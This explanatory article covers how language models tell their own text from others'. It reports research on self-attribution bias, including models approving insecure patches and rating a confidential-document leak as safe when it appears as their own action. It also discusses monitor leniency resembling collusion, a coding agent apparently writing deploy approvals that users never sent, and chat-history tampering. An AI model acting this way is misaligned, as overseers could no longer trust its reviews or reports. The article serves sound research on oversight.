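Llama 4 did no better than several models with fewer total parameters. It is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Ranjan and colleagues suggest that the number used per token matters more than the total, though six models are too few to establish this.

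Copying errors don't explain the poor results after a delay. Without feedback, the models correctly attributed 79.1% of the supplied words they had copied properly and 67.9% of those they had miscopied. Both figures are far below the near-perfect scores most models achieved on properly copied words in the first experiment.

#### Feedback and confidence

Telling the models whether they were right removed their preference for answering "external" but didn't improve their balanced accuracy, which went from 57.4% to 56.6%. The effect varied widely between models. For example, Llama 3.3 70B got better at telling the sources apart in the shorter conversations, where its d′ rose from 2.01 to 2.28.

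Gemma 3 12B fell to −0.95 in the same conditions, so it tended to attribute its own words to the user and the user's words to itself. It must have detected some difference between the two sources but matched it to the wrong answers. Feedback also multiplied the odds of a copying error by 3.7 across the models.

After a delay, the models' confidence did not indicate whether their answers were right. In conversations with both right and wrong answers, average confidence differed between the two by only 0.001 points on the six-point scale. Without feedback, confidence was 0.06 points higher for right answers, and with feedback it was lower by about the same amount.

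Llama 3.3 70B's better accuracy came with misleading confidence ratings. When it received feedback in the shorter conversations, a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one only 34% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A user who trusted its most confident answers would therefore have been wrong more often than one who ignored the ratings.

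Ranjan and colleagues didn't test Claude, but their results are another reason not to read much into its reply, "no that was your message". A model's confident statement about who said something may reflect only how that model usually talks.

### The same error as people make?

People and these models both tend to credit their own words to an outside source, but they seem to do it for different reasons. People are more likely to make this error with closely related words, because those words come to mind so easily. In the models, how closely two words were related had almost no effect on whether the model got the source right, and in the first experiment related words were slightly easier to copy correctly.

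The models rated the pairs they had completed themselves as more closely related than the user's pairs, by about 13 points out of 100. These ratings could have served as weak evidence of who had chosen the word, but the models don't seem to have used them.

The human results are useful mainly for comparing patterns of errors rather than error rates, because Ranjan and colleagues didn't run people and models through identical experiments. People in similar studies do much better than chance but make many mistakes. The models did better than people on some immediate questions and worse after a delay. Like the models, people can be just as confident in a wrong answer about an imagined word as in a right one.

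The task is also very different from an agent's work. A single word contains almost no style, and style was Claude's main clue to inserted text in other experiments. The six models are small or old compared with the best current ones, and the researchers ran them without random sampling. They also kept the default context length of Ollama, the program that ran the models. If any of the longer conversations exceeded that limit, a model would have had to answer about words it could no longer read.

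The experiment is relevant to the dispute over Claude Code because it shows that some models credit their own words to the user even when they have a straightforward record of the conversation. It doesn't test whether they do this with a whole message, or whether they would invent one. Researchers could test whether models misattribute a whole message by placing "Please deploy" in a correctly labelled assistant turn and later asking the model who wrote it. They could then repeat the test with the same instruction in the assistant's usual style. If the model credited only the first version to the user, the style would be the likely cause. If it credited both, a general tendency to attribute text to outside sources would explain the error better.

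## Does a model judge a text differently when it appears to be its own?

Developers often have a model check its own work. For example, a programming agent reviews the fix it has just written, or an assistant rates the risk of an action before the software carries it out. The text the model judges is in its own turn, and that can change its verdict even though nobody asks it about authorship.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A model has *self-attribution bias* if it rates an action as safer or more correct because the action appears as its own earlier output.

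### Separating position from authorship

The experiment places the same text, such as a code patch (a set of changes meant to fix a fault in a program), in three formats. In the baseline format, the user opens a new conversation with a message that contains the patch and asks for a rating. In the previous-turn format, the patch is in an assistant turn, and the user then asks for the rating. In the same-turn format, the model writes the patch and rates it in a single reply.

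Khullar and colleagues record the patch from the same-turn format and reuse it in the other two formats, so its style and quality stay constant. They also vary who wrote the patch. A model should rate any patch higher under the assistant tag if only position matters, and rate its own patch higher wherever it appears if only authorship matters.

### More lenient ratings

The patches addressed real software faults from SWE-bench, chosen because a weaker Llama model had failed to fix them. Each project's own tests showed which patches worked. When GPT-5's patches came in a user's message, the baseline format, its ratings separated working patches from failed ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format, where GPT-5 rated its work in the same reply. This means that GPT-5 ranked a random pair of one working and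 one failed patch wrongly about 1% of the time in the baseline format and 11% in the same-turn format. Its ratings rose most for the patches that failed.

In another test, the researchers planted code comments that seemed to come from the project's maintainers and encouraged insecure practices such as unsafe database queries. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed these comments. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the patch appeared to be its own work.

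In a simulated office, an assistant facing replacement could forward confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the baseline format, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Such reversals were uncommon, but reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. In an earlier version of the study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, researchers forced models to click a phishing link, and the models then rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

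The computer-use tests are weaker evidence than the code tests. In the baseline format, the model judged an action it might take, while in the other formats it judged one that had apparently already happened, and this change may account for some of the difference in results. The researchers also excluded cases in which a model refused to accept that it had taken a harmful action.

### Telling the model "you wrote this"

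Telling a model who wrote a text affected its ratings far less than moving the text into an assistant turn. The researchers kept insecure patches in the user's message and either told the model that it had written the patch, told it that another model had, or didn't mention an author. A given model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point out of ten across these three conditions. Models rated their own patches as much safer when the patches appeared in an assistant turn instead.

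Yet position alone usually had little effect on ratings of code either. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the patches appeared in an earlier assistant turn. That comparison changes both the rater and the author, but the researchers also tested many other pairs of models and found that the bias was strongest when the rater had written the patch. In a forum post about the work, also titled *Self-Attribution Bias*, they add that models showed little leniency towards their own code in the baseline format.

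| Who wrote the patch | Patch in a user's message | Patch in an assistant turn |
|---|---|---|
| The model rating it | Little leniency | Clear leniency |
| Another model | The standard for comparison | Usually little or no leniency |

For code, then, the bias seems to require both the assistant tag and text that the model wrote. Other tasks fit this pattern less neatly. In some computer tasks, models were more lenient about actions they hadn't chosen when those actions appeared under their tag. With essays the models hadn't written, seven of the ten were stricter on average when the essay appeared as their own, by up to 2.4 points for Gemma 3 27B.

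Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated the risk of code, and found that longer reasoning did not consistently change the bias. In some cases the bias weakened, perhaps because the extra text made the conversation less like the one in which the model had written the patch.

### The self-correction blind spot

A model can also fail to correct a mistake in its own turn that it would correct in a user's message. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted identical errors in both places. When a user asked for 1 + 1 and added that the answer was 3, a model explained that the answer was 2. When "The answer is 3" appeared in the assistant's turn, the model ended its reply without correcting it.

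Tsui measured the gap as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the assistant's turn) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's turn)

where accuracy is the share of problems on which the model still reaches the right answer. A model that recovers from 80% of a user's errors but only 28% of those in its own turn has a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% for 14 open models that don't reason before answering. These models clearly had the knowledge to fix many of the errors they left standing.

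However, the models had not made these errors themselves. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may not have known enough to catch the rest. The 64.5% figure therefore applies to planted errors, and would greatly overstate how many of its own mistakes a model could fix just by reading them under another tag.

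Moving the planted error between the user's message and the assistant's turn also changed more than the tag. The model starts a new turn after an error in the user's message, but continues an unfinished reply after an error in the assistant's turn. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the tag from the effect of this difference, and so attributes the result to conversational role, not authorship.

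The blind spot seems to come largely from training data. In ordinary collections of example replies, the typical reply has no correction words such as "wait" or "hold on". In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example has between 30 and 170. Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples of such reasoning, almost none of them about math, and its blind spot on math problems shrank by 76%. Reasoning models already had little or no blind spot.

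Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. Tsui also found a direction in two small models' internal states that separated errors in the assistant's turn from errors in the user's. Steering the models towards the "user" side made them correct more of the errors in their own turn. But "Wait" barely moved the models along this direction, so a model can apparently start checking its work without treating it as someone else's.

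The benefit of reasoning here is compatible with Khullar and colleagues' finding. A reasoning model has learned to interrupt itself while it works on a problem, which is a different skill from fairly rating work it has finished.

### Recognition, consistency and familiarity

A model might judge its own text leniently because it recognises the text as its own, because it stays consistent with what the assistant has already said, or because it favours familiar text.

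In 2024, Wataoka and colleagues proposed that models favor their own text because it is familiar, and they measured familiarity by perplexity. GPT-4 showed the strongest bias of their eight judges. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. The researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, so they never tested their explanation on it.

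Later work suggests that much of this apparent self-preference comes from uncertainty. A judge that gave the inferior answer to a question probably finds the question hard, and may pick between two answers almost at random. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one by another model, and counted only the extra preference for the judge's own. On average, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Some bias remained, however, and on general requests one Gemma model still favoured its own inferior answers by about 23 percentage points.

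Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, looked for bias where a program could check the right verdict, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a test. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed failures by unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no bias. To control for familiarity, they compared only the texts most predictable to each of nine open models. The ratio was still 1.48 for code, so familiarity doesn't explain all of the bias, but it was 0.94 for simple instructions and 1.03 for medical advice.

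The same nine judges were biased towards their own code when they correctly identified it, with a ratio of 1.88, but not when they failed to identify it, with a ratio of 0.72. This suggests that recognition causes the bias, as does the earlier finding that training models to recognise their own summaries also made them rate those summaries more highly. But thinking that a program works could instead make a judge more likely both to pass it and to claim it as its own, since models tend to claim successful bug fixes.

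Khullar and colleagues avoid some of these problems by moving a single text instead of comparing different ones. A fixed preference for certain wording can't explain why the same patch gets a better rating in another place. Familiarity could still contribute, because a patch is probably most predictable to the model in the place where the model wrote it.

The best evidence for consistency comes from Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then let it reconsider, often after advice from a fictitious second model. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first choice, and 32.5% of the time when the researchers hid it.

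Gemma wasn't just copying the visible answer. In an easier task, choosing which of two numbers was even, the researchers replaced its first answer with the wrong one, and it switched 74.5% of the time. When they repeated the latitude test but told Gemma that the first answer came from another model, it changed the answer about equally often whether the answer was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%). *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) makes a related argument about the confidence models report.

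In this experiment, a statement about authorship made a large difference, although similar statements hardly affected the ratings of code. The two results may be compatible, because Khullar and colleagues tested such statements only on patches in a user's message, where the model had no visible commitment. Telling a model that an earlier answer came from someone else may remove a commitment, even though telling it that it wrote a pasted text may not create one.

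Telling a model which system it is can also change which name it favours. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o preferred a fictional system called Kingo when told that it was Kingo. This result concerns the model's attitude to names rather than its judgement of a particular piece of work.

No single explanation fits all the results. Consistency fits the blind spot and some of the computer tasks, where models accepted other people's words under their own tag, but it doesn't explain why other models' patches gained so little from the same position. Recognition explains that difference, but not why a model is hardly lenient towards its own patch in a user's message. Familiarity that depends on position could explain both findings about code, but not Gemma's response to being told that another model had answered.

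The most likely explanation combines these accounts, so that a model may defend text in its own turn more strongly when the text also resembles what it would have written. The code experiments can't show whether the resemblance matters because the model recognises the text as its own or because the text is familiar, since a model's own patch is usually both recognisable and predictable.

### Reviewing work in a new conversation

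Khullar and colleagues recommend having the model judge the work in a new conversation. This takes more computation than a follow-up question, because the software can't reuse the key-value cache from the original conversation. But rewording a follow-up question is unlikely to be enough, since the stated author had little effect on the model's judgments.

Developers also need to test a reviewer model on its own output, in the format they will use. Suppose a developer tests a model on another model's patches and uses the results to set the rating below which the software rejects a patch. The model may separate good patches from faulty ones almost perfectly in this test, but it will let more faulty patches through once it starts judging its own. The same problem could affect "confessions", in which a model answers a follow-up question about whether it misbehaved.

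This leniency can resemble collusion, in which a model secretly pursuing its own goals protects another copy of itself. The models in these experiments probably had no such plan, so a monitor's leniency toward its own harmful actions is not strong evidence of collusion. The leniency can still make a monitor unreliable, even if it has no hidden goals.

Evidence is mixed on whether a fresh session improves ordinary reviews. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. The F1 score was 28.6% in a fresh session and 21.7% for a second review in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and the difference from the fresh session could be due to chance. The study is small, and Song excluded one set of results after failing to verify its records.

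Starting a new conversation still leaves the model judging its own work. Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed code test as passed when the code was its own as when it came from an unrelated model, even though the code was presented as material to review. The ratio is so high partly because GPT-5 rarely made this mistake with other models' code and its own mistakes were harder to spot, but a large bias remained among programs of similar difficulty. More reasoning didn't reduce its bias on simpler instructions. A majority vote by five models from different families cut the ratio for GPT-5's code to about 4, but some bias remained, partly because the judges tended to miss the same faults.

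## What do these results show about self and other in a system without a body?

Language models distinguish their own text from other text by role tags, style and traces of what they were about to write. Animals have a similar problem, because their own movements cause much of what they see, hear and feel. The best-known explanation of their solution is the *comparator account*. Comparing it with a language model shows which parts of that solution the model lacks.

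### How people recognise their own movements

Suppose a person wants to switch on a light. In the classical comparator account, which *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* describes and then disputes, the brain works out a command that will make the hand press the switch. It sends the command to the muscles and keeps a copy, the *efference copy*, from which it predicts what the person will see and feel. It then compares the prediction with what arrives:

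error = sensation that arrives − sensation predicted from the copied command

A small prediction error suggests that the person caused the event, and a large one suggests that something else did. The brain also damps down sensations it predicted correctly, so that outside events stand out (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026, *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*). This damping is the usual explanation of why people can't tickle themselves.

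The account is well supported as a theory of how people control their movements. According to the review *The Senses of Agency and Ownership*, it is less clear whether the account also explains how people know they have acted. Hila (2025), in *An Enactivist Approach to Human-Computer Interaction*, cites patients with brain damage who can't detect mismatches between their movements and what they see, yet feel as much in control as before. *Embodied Predictions, Agency, and Psychosis* summarises a different theory, proposed by Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley, that people infer they caused an action when a fitting intention came before it.

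People therefore probably use several cues, and a model wouldn't need a perfect comparator to tell self from other.

### The same parts in a language model

| Part of the comparator | Closest match in a language model | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The topic the model is likely to choose | Every run of the same prompt starts with the same tendency |
| Command to the muscles | The token that the software draws | The draw happens outside the model |
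| Copy of the command | None | Nothing records which token the software drew |
| Predicted sensation | The probabilities for the next token | They cover many tokens, and they also determine the draw |
| Sensation that arrives | The token the model reads back | It has the same form as a token that somebody typed |
| Comparison | How surprising the token is | It shows only whether the model was likely to write the token |

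The most important gap is that a language model has no equivalent of an efference copy, which reflects the command the brain actually sent. The model assigns probabilities to every possible next token before the software draws one, and its input doesn't show whether the software drew a token or a developer typed it.

A model also has no separate sense channel. When a person moves a hand, the result comes back as touch and sight, which differ in form from the command and can be altered by the world along the way. A model's output token comes back as the same token, so comparing what the model sent with what arrived would reveal any tampering, but the model has no record of what it sent.

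It can still compare the word that arrived with its own prediction. Suppose that an insertion is as likely as not, that the model gives a word w the probability P(w), and that an outsider would insert it with probability Q(w). Then

odds that the model produced w = P(w) / Q(w)

To use invented numbers, if the model would produce "pizza" 60% of the time and an outsider 20% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 that the model wrote it. If the model would produce "haggis" 1% of the time and an outsider 20%, the odds are 20 to 1 against the model having written it. Over a longer text the ratios multiply, so many slightly unlikely words can add up to strong evidence. But if the outsider imitates the model perfectly, their probabilities are equal for every word and the odds don't change.

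The comparison can also fail when nobody has tampered with the text. In one run out of a hundred, the software will draw "haggis" from the model's own probabilities, and the word will look like someone else's. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, warns against treating such a draw as the model's preference when its scores favoured something else. A model that said it hadn't meant to say "haggis" would therefore have some justification.

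Damping has no close match in language models either. A cricket can respond less to its own chirps, but a model needs its own earlier words to finish a sentence. The closest effect is the drop in entropy when a post-trained model reads its own text. The model becomes more certain about what comes next, but no less responsive to what it has read.

### A mark for the model's own role

Li and colleagues looked for a simple counterpart to the signal with which animals mark their own actions. For 150 neutral descriptions under the assistant, user and system tags, they measured the distances between the internal states of 25 open models:

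R = distance(user, system) / average of distance(assistant, user) and distance(assistant, system)

A value well below 1 means the assistant version stands apart from the other two. Thirteen models consistently set the assistant version apart in at least one of their later layers. When Li and colleagues asked who had written the message, seven models picked out the assistant messages, and all seven were among those thirteen. If the two abilities were unrelated, this would happen 0.4% of the time.

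The researchers then edited the mark in six of the seven models. When they changed an assistant message's values along eight directions per layer to those it would have had as a user message, the models claimed it as their own at most 7% of the time. The reverse edit made every model claim user messages more often, though only slightly in some.

The mark also affects behaviour when nobody asks about authorship. In a guessing game, a message announced that its writer had picked a secret number. The model should wait for a guess if the message was its own and make a guess if it was the user's. In the models that could play the game, editing the mark shifted their behaviour between waiting and guessing in the predicted direction.

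These models process text tagged as their own differently from text tagged as someone else's. But the researchers wrote all the texts, so this difference follows the role tag and not the real author. A forged assistant turn would be processed the same way as a real one. An animal, by contrast, can recognize its own movements using an efference copy, which is a copy of the motor command generated inside the animal.

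In one model, Qwen3.8-27B, the mark depended heavily on a formatting detail, the empty reasoning block that the model's software adds to assistant messages. Without that block, and with reasoning switched off, the model's probability of claiming its messages fell from 0.79 to 0.10. The two gpt-oss models kept most of the effect when the researchers hid the extra tokens.

Ye and colleagues found that style outweighs tags, which seems to conflict with these results. The findings probably differ because Li and colleagues used texts with no distinctive style, so style could not outweigh the tag.

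Twelve of the 25 models had no such mark, and whether a model had one was unrelated to its score on hard science questions. Qwen3.6-27B lacked the mark, although it has the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B. Li and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the mark develops when developers train a model as an agent, because an agent has to keep its own records apart from everything else it reads.

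### Simulator, enactor or reader of clues

Researchers disagree about what kind of system would produce such results. On one view, a language model is a simulator, which can play any character from its training data and has no identity of its own. The pseudonymous writer Janus set out this view in 2022. Murray Shanahan and colleagues developed it in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), where they compare a chat model to someone playing twenty questions who never picks an object but gives consistent answers and, at the end, names something that fits them all.

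Shkolnikov describes a way to show this. A user asks a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 in secret and reply only "DONE". The software runs many such games without any randomness until the user asks for the number, so the model's state is identical in all of them up to that point. The software then draws each answer at random. If the answers differ, the model can't have chosen a different number in each game before the user asked.

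A post-trained model's early choice of topic doesn't refute this argument. If Llama usually answers "Think of a food" with pizza, its state before the first word favours pizza just as much in the runs where it then writes about something else. Its cached intention is a tendency that all the runs share. A reasoning model can make a choice for one run by writing it in its hidden reasoning, but it loses the choice if the software deletes that reasoning before the next turn.

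The assistant's special status is harder to explain on the simulator view. After post-training, for example, Llama's entropy is lowest on the default assistant's own text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a version of the view that allows for this. It proposes that a model learns many characters in its first stage of training and that post-training selects and refines one of them. The assistant would then be special because it is the character the model has been trained most to play.

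G. and Lindsey suggest a larger change, from simulation to *enaction*. An enactor predicts what a character would say and also treats its outputs as actions that will shape what it reads next. They expected such a model to respond differently to its own text, be more certain when continuing it, and form plans earlier. Their results matched all three predictions.

Two findings are hard to explain on the enactor view. OLMo-3's special response to its own text appeared before any training on its own output. Such training later strengthened the response, but the experience of acting can't have produced it. If Claude did write the approvals that users never sent, it was continuing both sides of a conversation, as a simulator would.

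Llama and Claude changed their answers when researchers swapped the cache or planted a concept and left the words alone, so at least these two models can use something besides the visible text. A more sceptical view, that models only use surface clues, can't explain those changes, though it does explain many of the recognition scores and why Claude rarely detected inserted text that imitated its style. We don't know how much the two models use anything besides the text when nobody asks what they meant.

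In ordinary tests, models seem to rely mostly on surface clues, though some also have internal traces that affect their answers. The evidence doesn't distinguish an enactor from a simulator that is well practiced at one role, because both should treat the assistant's text differently from other text.

### Which self?

The experiments point to different selves depending on what they measured. Llama's claims of authorship depended on the assistant character, while its entropy depended on both the character and the weights. The mark that Li and colleagues found depends on the tag, and Claude's answers about forced words depended on the state of a single conversation.

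G. found that the character Llama is playing also changes which text it treats as not its own. When playing a pirate, Llama claimed a dragon character's summaries as its own with an average probability of 0.97, but when playing the dragon, it claimed the pirate's with an average probability of only 0.30. If the model simply judged how alike the two voices were, the two numbers should have been similar.

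For characters far from the assistant, the best predictor of a claim was

advantage = (assistant's entropy on the text) − (current character's entropy on the text)

When Llama played a character, it tended to claim texts that were much easier to predict as that character than as the assistant. Who had written the text mattered less. G. also tried 22 other characters as the point of comparison, and the assistant was still among the three best for seven of the eight most distinctive characters. When Llama plays a pirate, for example, it seems to judge whether a text is more like the pirate than like the assistant, more than whether it wrote the text. These are correlations in one model, and G. found no comparable reference for the assistant's own judgements.

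The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. That may be the best answer to whom the user is talking to, but Llama's claims don't follow it, because Llama wrote its summaries in one conversation and claimed them as its own in another.

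Asking a model what "self" refers to in its case won't settle the question if training can change the answer. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) explores this by training models on plain statements about what they are, then testing, among other things, whether they treat an identical copy running elsewhere as themselves.

Embodied theories of mind raise a more basic objection. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, argue that a living thing produces itself through its own activity, whereas a language model is neither the product of its activity nor directly affected by it. This is true of the weights, which a chat leaves unchanged, but less true of the conversation, which the model builds token by token and which affects everything it computes afterwards. Users and tools also add to the conversation, however, so it doesn't have the sort of boundary a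 body has.

### Can a model be wrong about who "I" is?

Some first-person judgements can't be about the wrong person. Someone who feels a pain and thinks "I am in pain" can't be right that somebody is in pain but wrong about who it is. That mistake is possible for someone who sees a bandaged arm in a mirror and thinks "My arm is bandaged", because the arm may be another person's. Philosophers call the judgement about pain *immune to error through misidentification*, an idea they associate with Sydney Shoemaker. Geiping (2026) notes in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* that judgements about the felt position of one's limbs have the same immunity. Gareth Evans made a similar point about judgements based on feeling rather than looking.

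When a model outputs "I said that", it is usually in the position of a person identifying someone in a mirror. Someone clearly wrote the text, but the model has to infer who. DeepSeek V3 inferred wrongly when it accepted pirate-style insertions as its own.

"I was going to say pizza" is a better candidate for immunity to misidentification, at least if the model bases it on traces in its cache. Normally those traces can come only from its own computation in this conversation, so it can't mistake someone else's plan for its own. But after a cache swap like G. and Lindsey's, the model treats a plan from another run as its own. Shoemaker imagined a similar case in which a person remembers from the inside what somebody else did. For models, this is an ordinary laboratory procedure, so any immunity holds only if nobody has edited the cache.

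Even reliable evidence that a model was about to produce a word doesn't show that the model wrote it, because a developer may have typed the same word.

*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) raises the question of whether a model's "I" refers to the system at all. The paper argues that a report is about the system that produces it only if "I" refers to that system. One could hold that "I" in an assistant turn always refers to the deployed system, whatever the system says. On that view, DeepSeek's claim to have written the pirate text would be about DeepSeek, but it would still be false because DeepSeek hadn't written the text.

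### Knowing oneself by interpretation

If a model can't know directly that it said something, it has to infer it from evidence, as an observer would. People may do this more often than they realise. The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that people partly infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, as when someone concludes they were hungry because they ate so much. The philosopher Peter Carruthers holds that people understand their own minds with the same interpretive ability they use to understand others.

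*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned position, and they explained their choice by differences that didn't exist.

Models produce similar explanations. Opus 4.1 invented reasons for having said "bread", and Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed to remember fixing a bug that another model had fixed. Models' general self-descriptions may not rest on much self-observation either. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that models describe themselves consistently, with reliabilities of 0.8 to 0.95, but that the descriptions fit other models about as well. The models may be repeating a general idea of what chat models are like.

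Claude's answer can't depend only on interpreting the visible text, because planting a concept changed the answer without changing the text. Carruthers's theory could accommodate this, since it says that people interpret their inner speech and mental images as well as their behaviour. A mismatch inside the model could be further evidence for it to interpret.

Models can be much worse at judging what they themselves know than what others know. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) tested whether models kept track of what they and a teammate knew. Asked directly, they were right 95.0% of the time about the teammate and 61.5% about themselves. When they had to act on this knowledge, they scored 89.3% for the teammate and 53.2% for themselves. When the prompt made the relevant information explicit, the score for themselves rose to 91.9%. The models could evidently reason about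 their own knowledge, but often didn't treat it as something they had to work out, as they did with the teammate's.

### Choice blindness

People can also fail to notice that someone has changed their answer, which psychologists call *choice blindness*. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between two photographs of faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and then asked the people to explain their choice. According to Wu, people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and they gave detailed reasons for choices they had never made. When the answers were moral opinions, people noticed between a third and a half of the changes.

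Wu ran a similar test with 50 people who compared pairs of chatbot replies. On four of each person's trials, the next page showed the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They noticed 9% of the swaps. Some who missed a swap still gave reasons that matched their original choice, so some of the earlier judgement remained.

Wu then had fifteen models choose between two replies and explain why, and calmly told each model that it had preferred the other reply. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. The models could reread their first answer, which a person in the faces experiment couldn't do. When the first answer was only a letter, with no explanation, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, even though the letter was still in its context window. Six models still rejected the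 false claim almost every time.

A model can correctly identify its earlier choice and still abandon it under pressure. When Wu described the choice correctly but pressed the models to change it, a typical model did so about 91% of the time.

The prefill tests by Wang and colleagues parallel the faces experiment more closely than Wu's work does. Johansson and Hall changed the evidence in front of people, and Wang and colleagues changed the model's record by inserting earlier turns, whereas Wu left the record intact and misdescribed it. Opus 4.5 flagged only 9% of the inserted turns that went against its preference.

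That rate happens to resemble the human ones, but the failures differ. A person in the faces experiment had made a choice a moment earlier and had some memory of it. Opus 4.5 had never made the original choice in the conversation it read. It had only a tendency to choose a certain way, which the researchers had measured in other conversations, so missing the insertion doesn't mean it had forgotten anything.

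### Training a model to report its own states

People learn to judge where their limbs are partly by checking what they feel against what they see. Models get no comparable feedback in ordinary training, because developers don't show them their internal states. Geiping trained models to report such states and calls the result a digital analogue of *proprioception*, the sense of the body's position and movement.

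Geiping sets three conditions. The state must exist whether or not the model reports it, so that an observer with full access can check the report. The state must not be directly visible in the text. And when the state changes naturally, the report must change too, even if the text stays the same.

The main example comes from mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small networks called experts. A trained model has to answer questions such as which expert ranked highest in layer 17 for the word "cat". With 256 experts in a layer, a random guess would be right 0.4% of the time. Other questions are about the entropy of a prediction, the third most likely next token, or the layer at which the model settled on its prediction.

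Training changes the states the model has to report, so answers recorded earlier may no longer be correct. A model trained on old answers could improve only by guessing from the wording. Geiping therefore took the correct answer from the same run of the model that training was about to adjust. The training also gave less weight to answers that a simple table of words and their usual experts could supply.

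The models learned most of the tasks, but they did not learn to estimate the top expert's share of the routing. The smaller model that Geiping studied most closely could also answer questions about tokens in its earlier answers to such questions. In the other model families, accuracy about the model's own turns varied widely. Many of the correct answers changed during training, and the trained models mostly gave the new answers.

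Geiping's strictest test used cases where two experts were almost tied. Even when the text is identical, tiny rounding differences that depend on how many requests the computer handles at once can change which expert wins. The models named one of the two, but were no better than chance at identifying the winner. So on this test they didn't meet the condition that reports follow the state when the text stays the same. They may have inferred the likely expert from the text instead of detecting which one was used. In another test, Geiping forced changes in the routing, and the models did better than chance except when a random expert replaced the top one. This suggests some access to the state itself.

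The training had only small effects on other behaviour. The models less often claimed human attributes, such as being able to scratch their heads, and became slightly better at answering some questions about themselves.

Geiping didn't test whether the models also became better at noticing inserted text. But one training question asks what probability the model gave to the token that came next, which is the prediction half of a comparator. A model that answered it reliably could report that it had given "haggis" a 1% probability, but it still couldn't tell whether the software had drawn the word or a developer had typed it.

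## How can anyone establish what a model wrote?

The server that runs a model could record which words the model generated and which a developer typed. People who later argue about what a chatbot told them seldom have that record. They have a saved conversation, which several programs and people may have changed since, often for good reasons.

### Where the record and the output diverge

Whoever runs the calling program can change the conversation history before sending it back to the model. Many chat products also let users edit a message or regenerate a reply, and the saved conversation may then show only the last version. A reader who sees a startling reply may therefore not know that it was the one odd result in, for example, fifty tries.

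Anthropic returns only the continuation of a prefill, and the developer's code joins the two, so the saved reply may not show where Claude's words began.

Turns with the assistant label can also come from several models. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking*, a router (a service that passes requests to different models) or a fallback after a refusal can switch a conversation to another model without any change in the developer's code. A turn can even come from another company's model.

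When a conversation grows too long for the context window, software may replace the old turns with a summary, which is called *compaction*. OpenAI carries the earlier state forward in an encrypted item that it describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable", so someone who reads the log can't find out what the model received in place of its earlier words.

Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that the readable version of Claude's reasoning is a summary written by a different model. A lawyer who quoted Claude's "thinking" word for word from a log would therefore be quoting the other model's paraphrase. The newest models don't return even the summary unless the developer asks for it.

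MITRE's *Manipulate User LLM Chat History* (AML.T0092), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, describes intruders who edit or delete messages, or add new conversations, to hide what they did in a user's account. The victim may not notice, because many chat programs load the history only when the user first opens a chat.

Anyone with an image editor can also alter a screenshot, and even an unaltered one shows only part of what the model read and wrote.

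### One changed number

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chat assistant how long they have to return a jacket. The shop allows 30 days, but the model answers, "You have 90 days to return it." Two months later, the customer brings the jacket back with a screenshot of that reply. By then, an employee has changed "90" to "30" in the shop's database, and the shop accuses the customer of editing the screenshot.

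| Who might detect the change | What they would need |
|---|---|
| The customer | Their own copy, which may not convince anyone else |
| The shop | The original response, stored apart from the history that its program resends |
| The provider | Its own copy of the response, or a later request whose history no longer matches |
| The model | A clue in the style or content of the reply |
| A court | Copies from independent sources, or a record that the shop couldn't alter |

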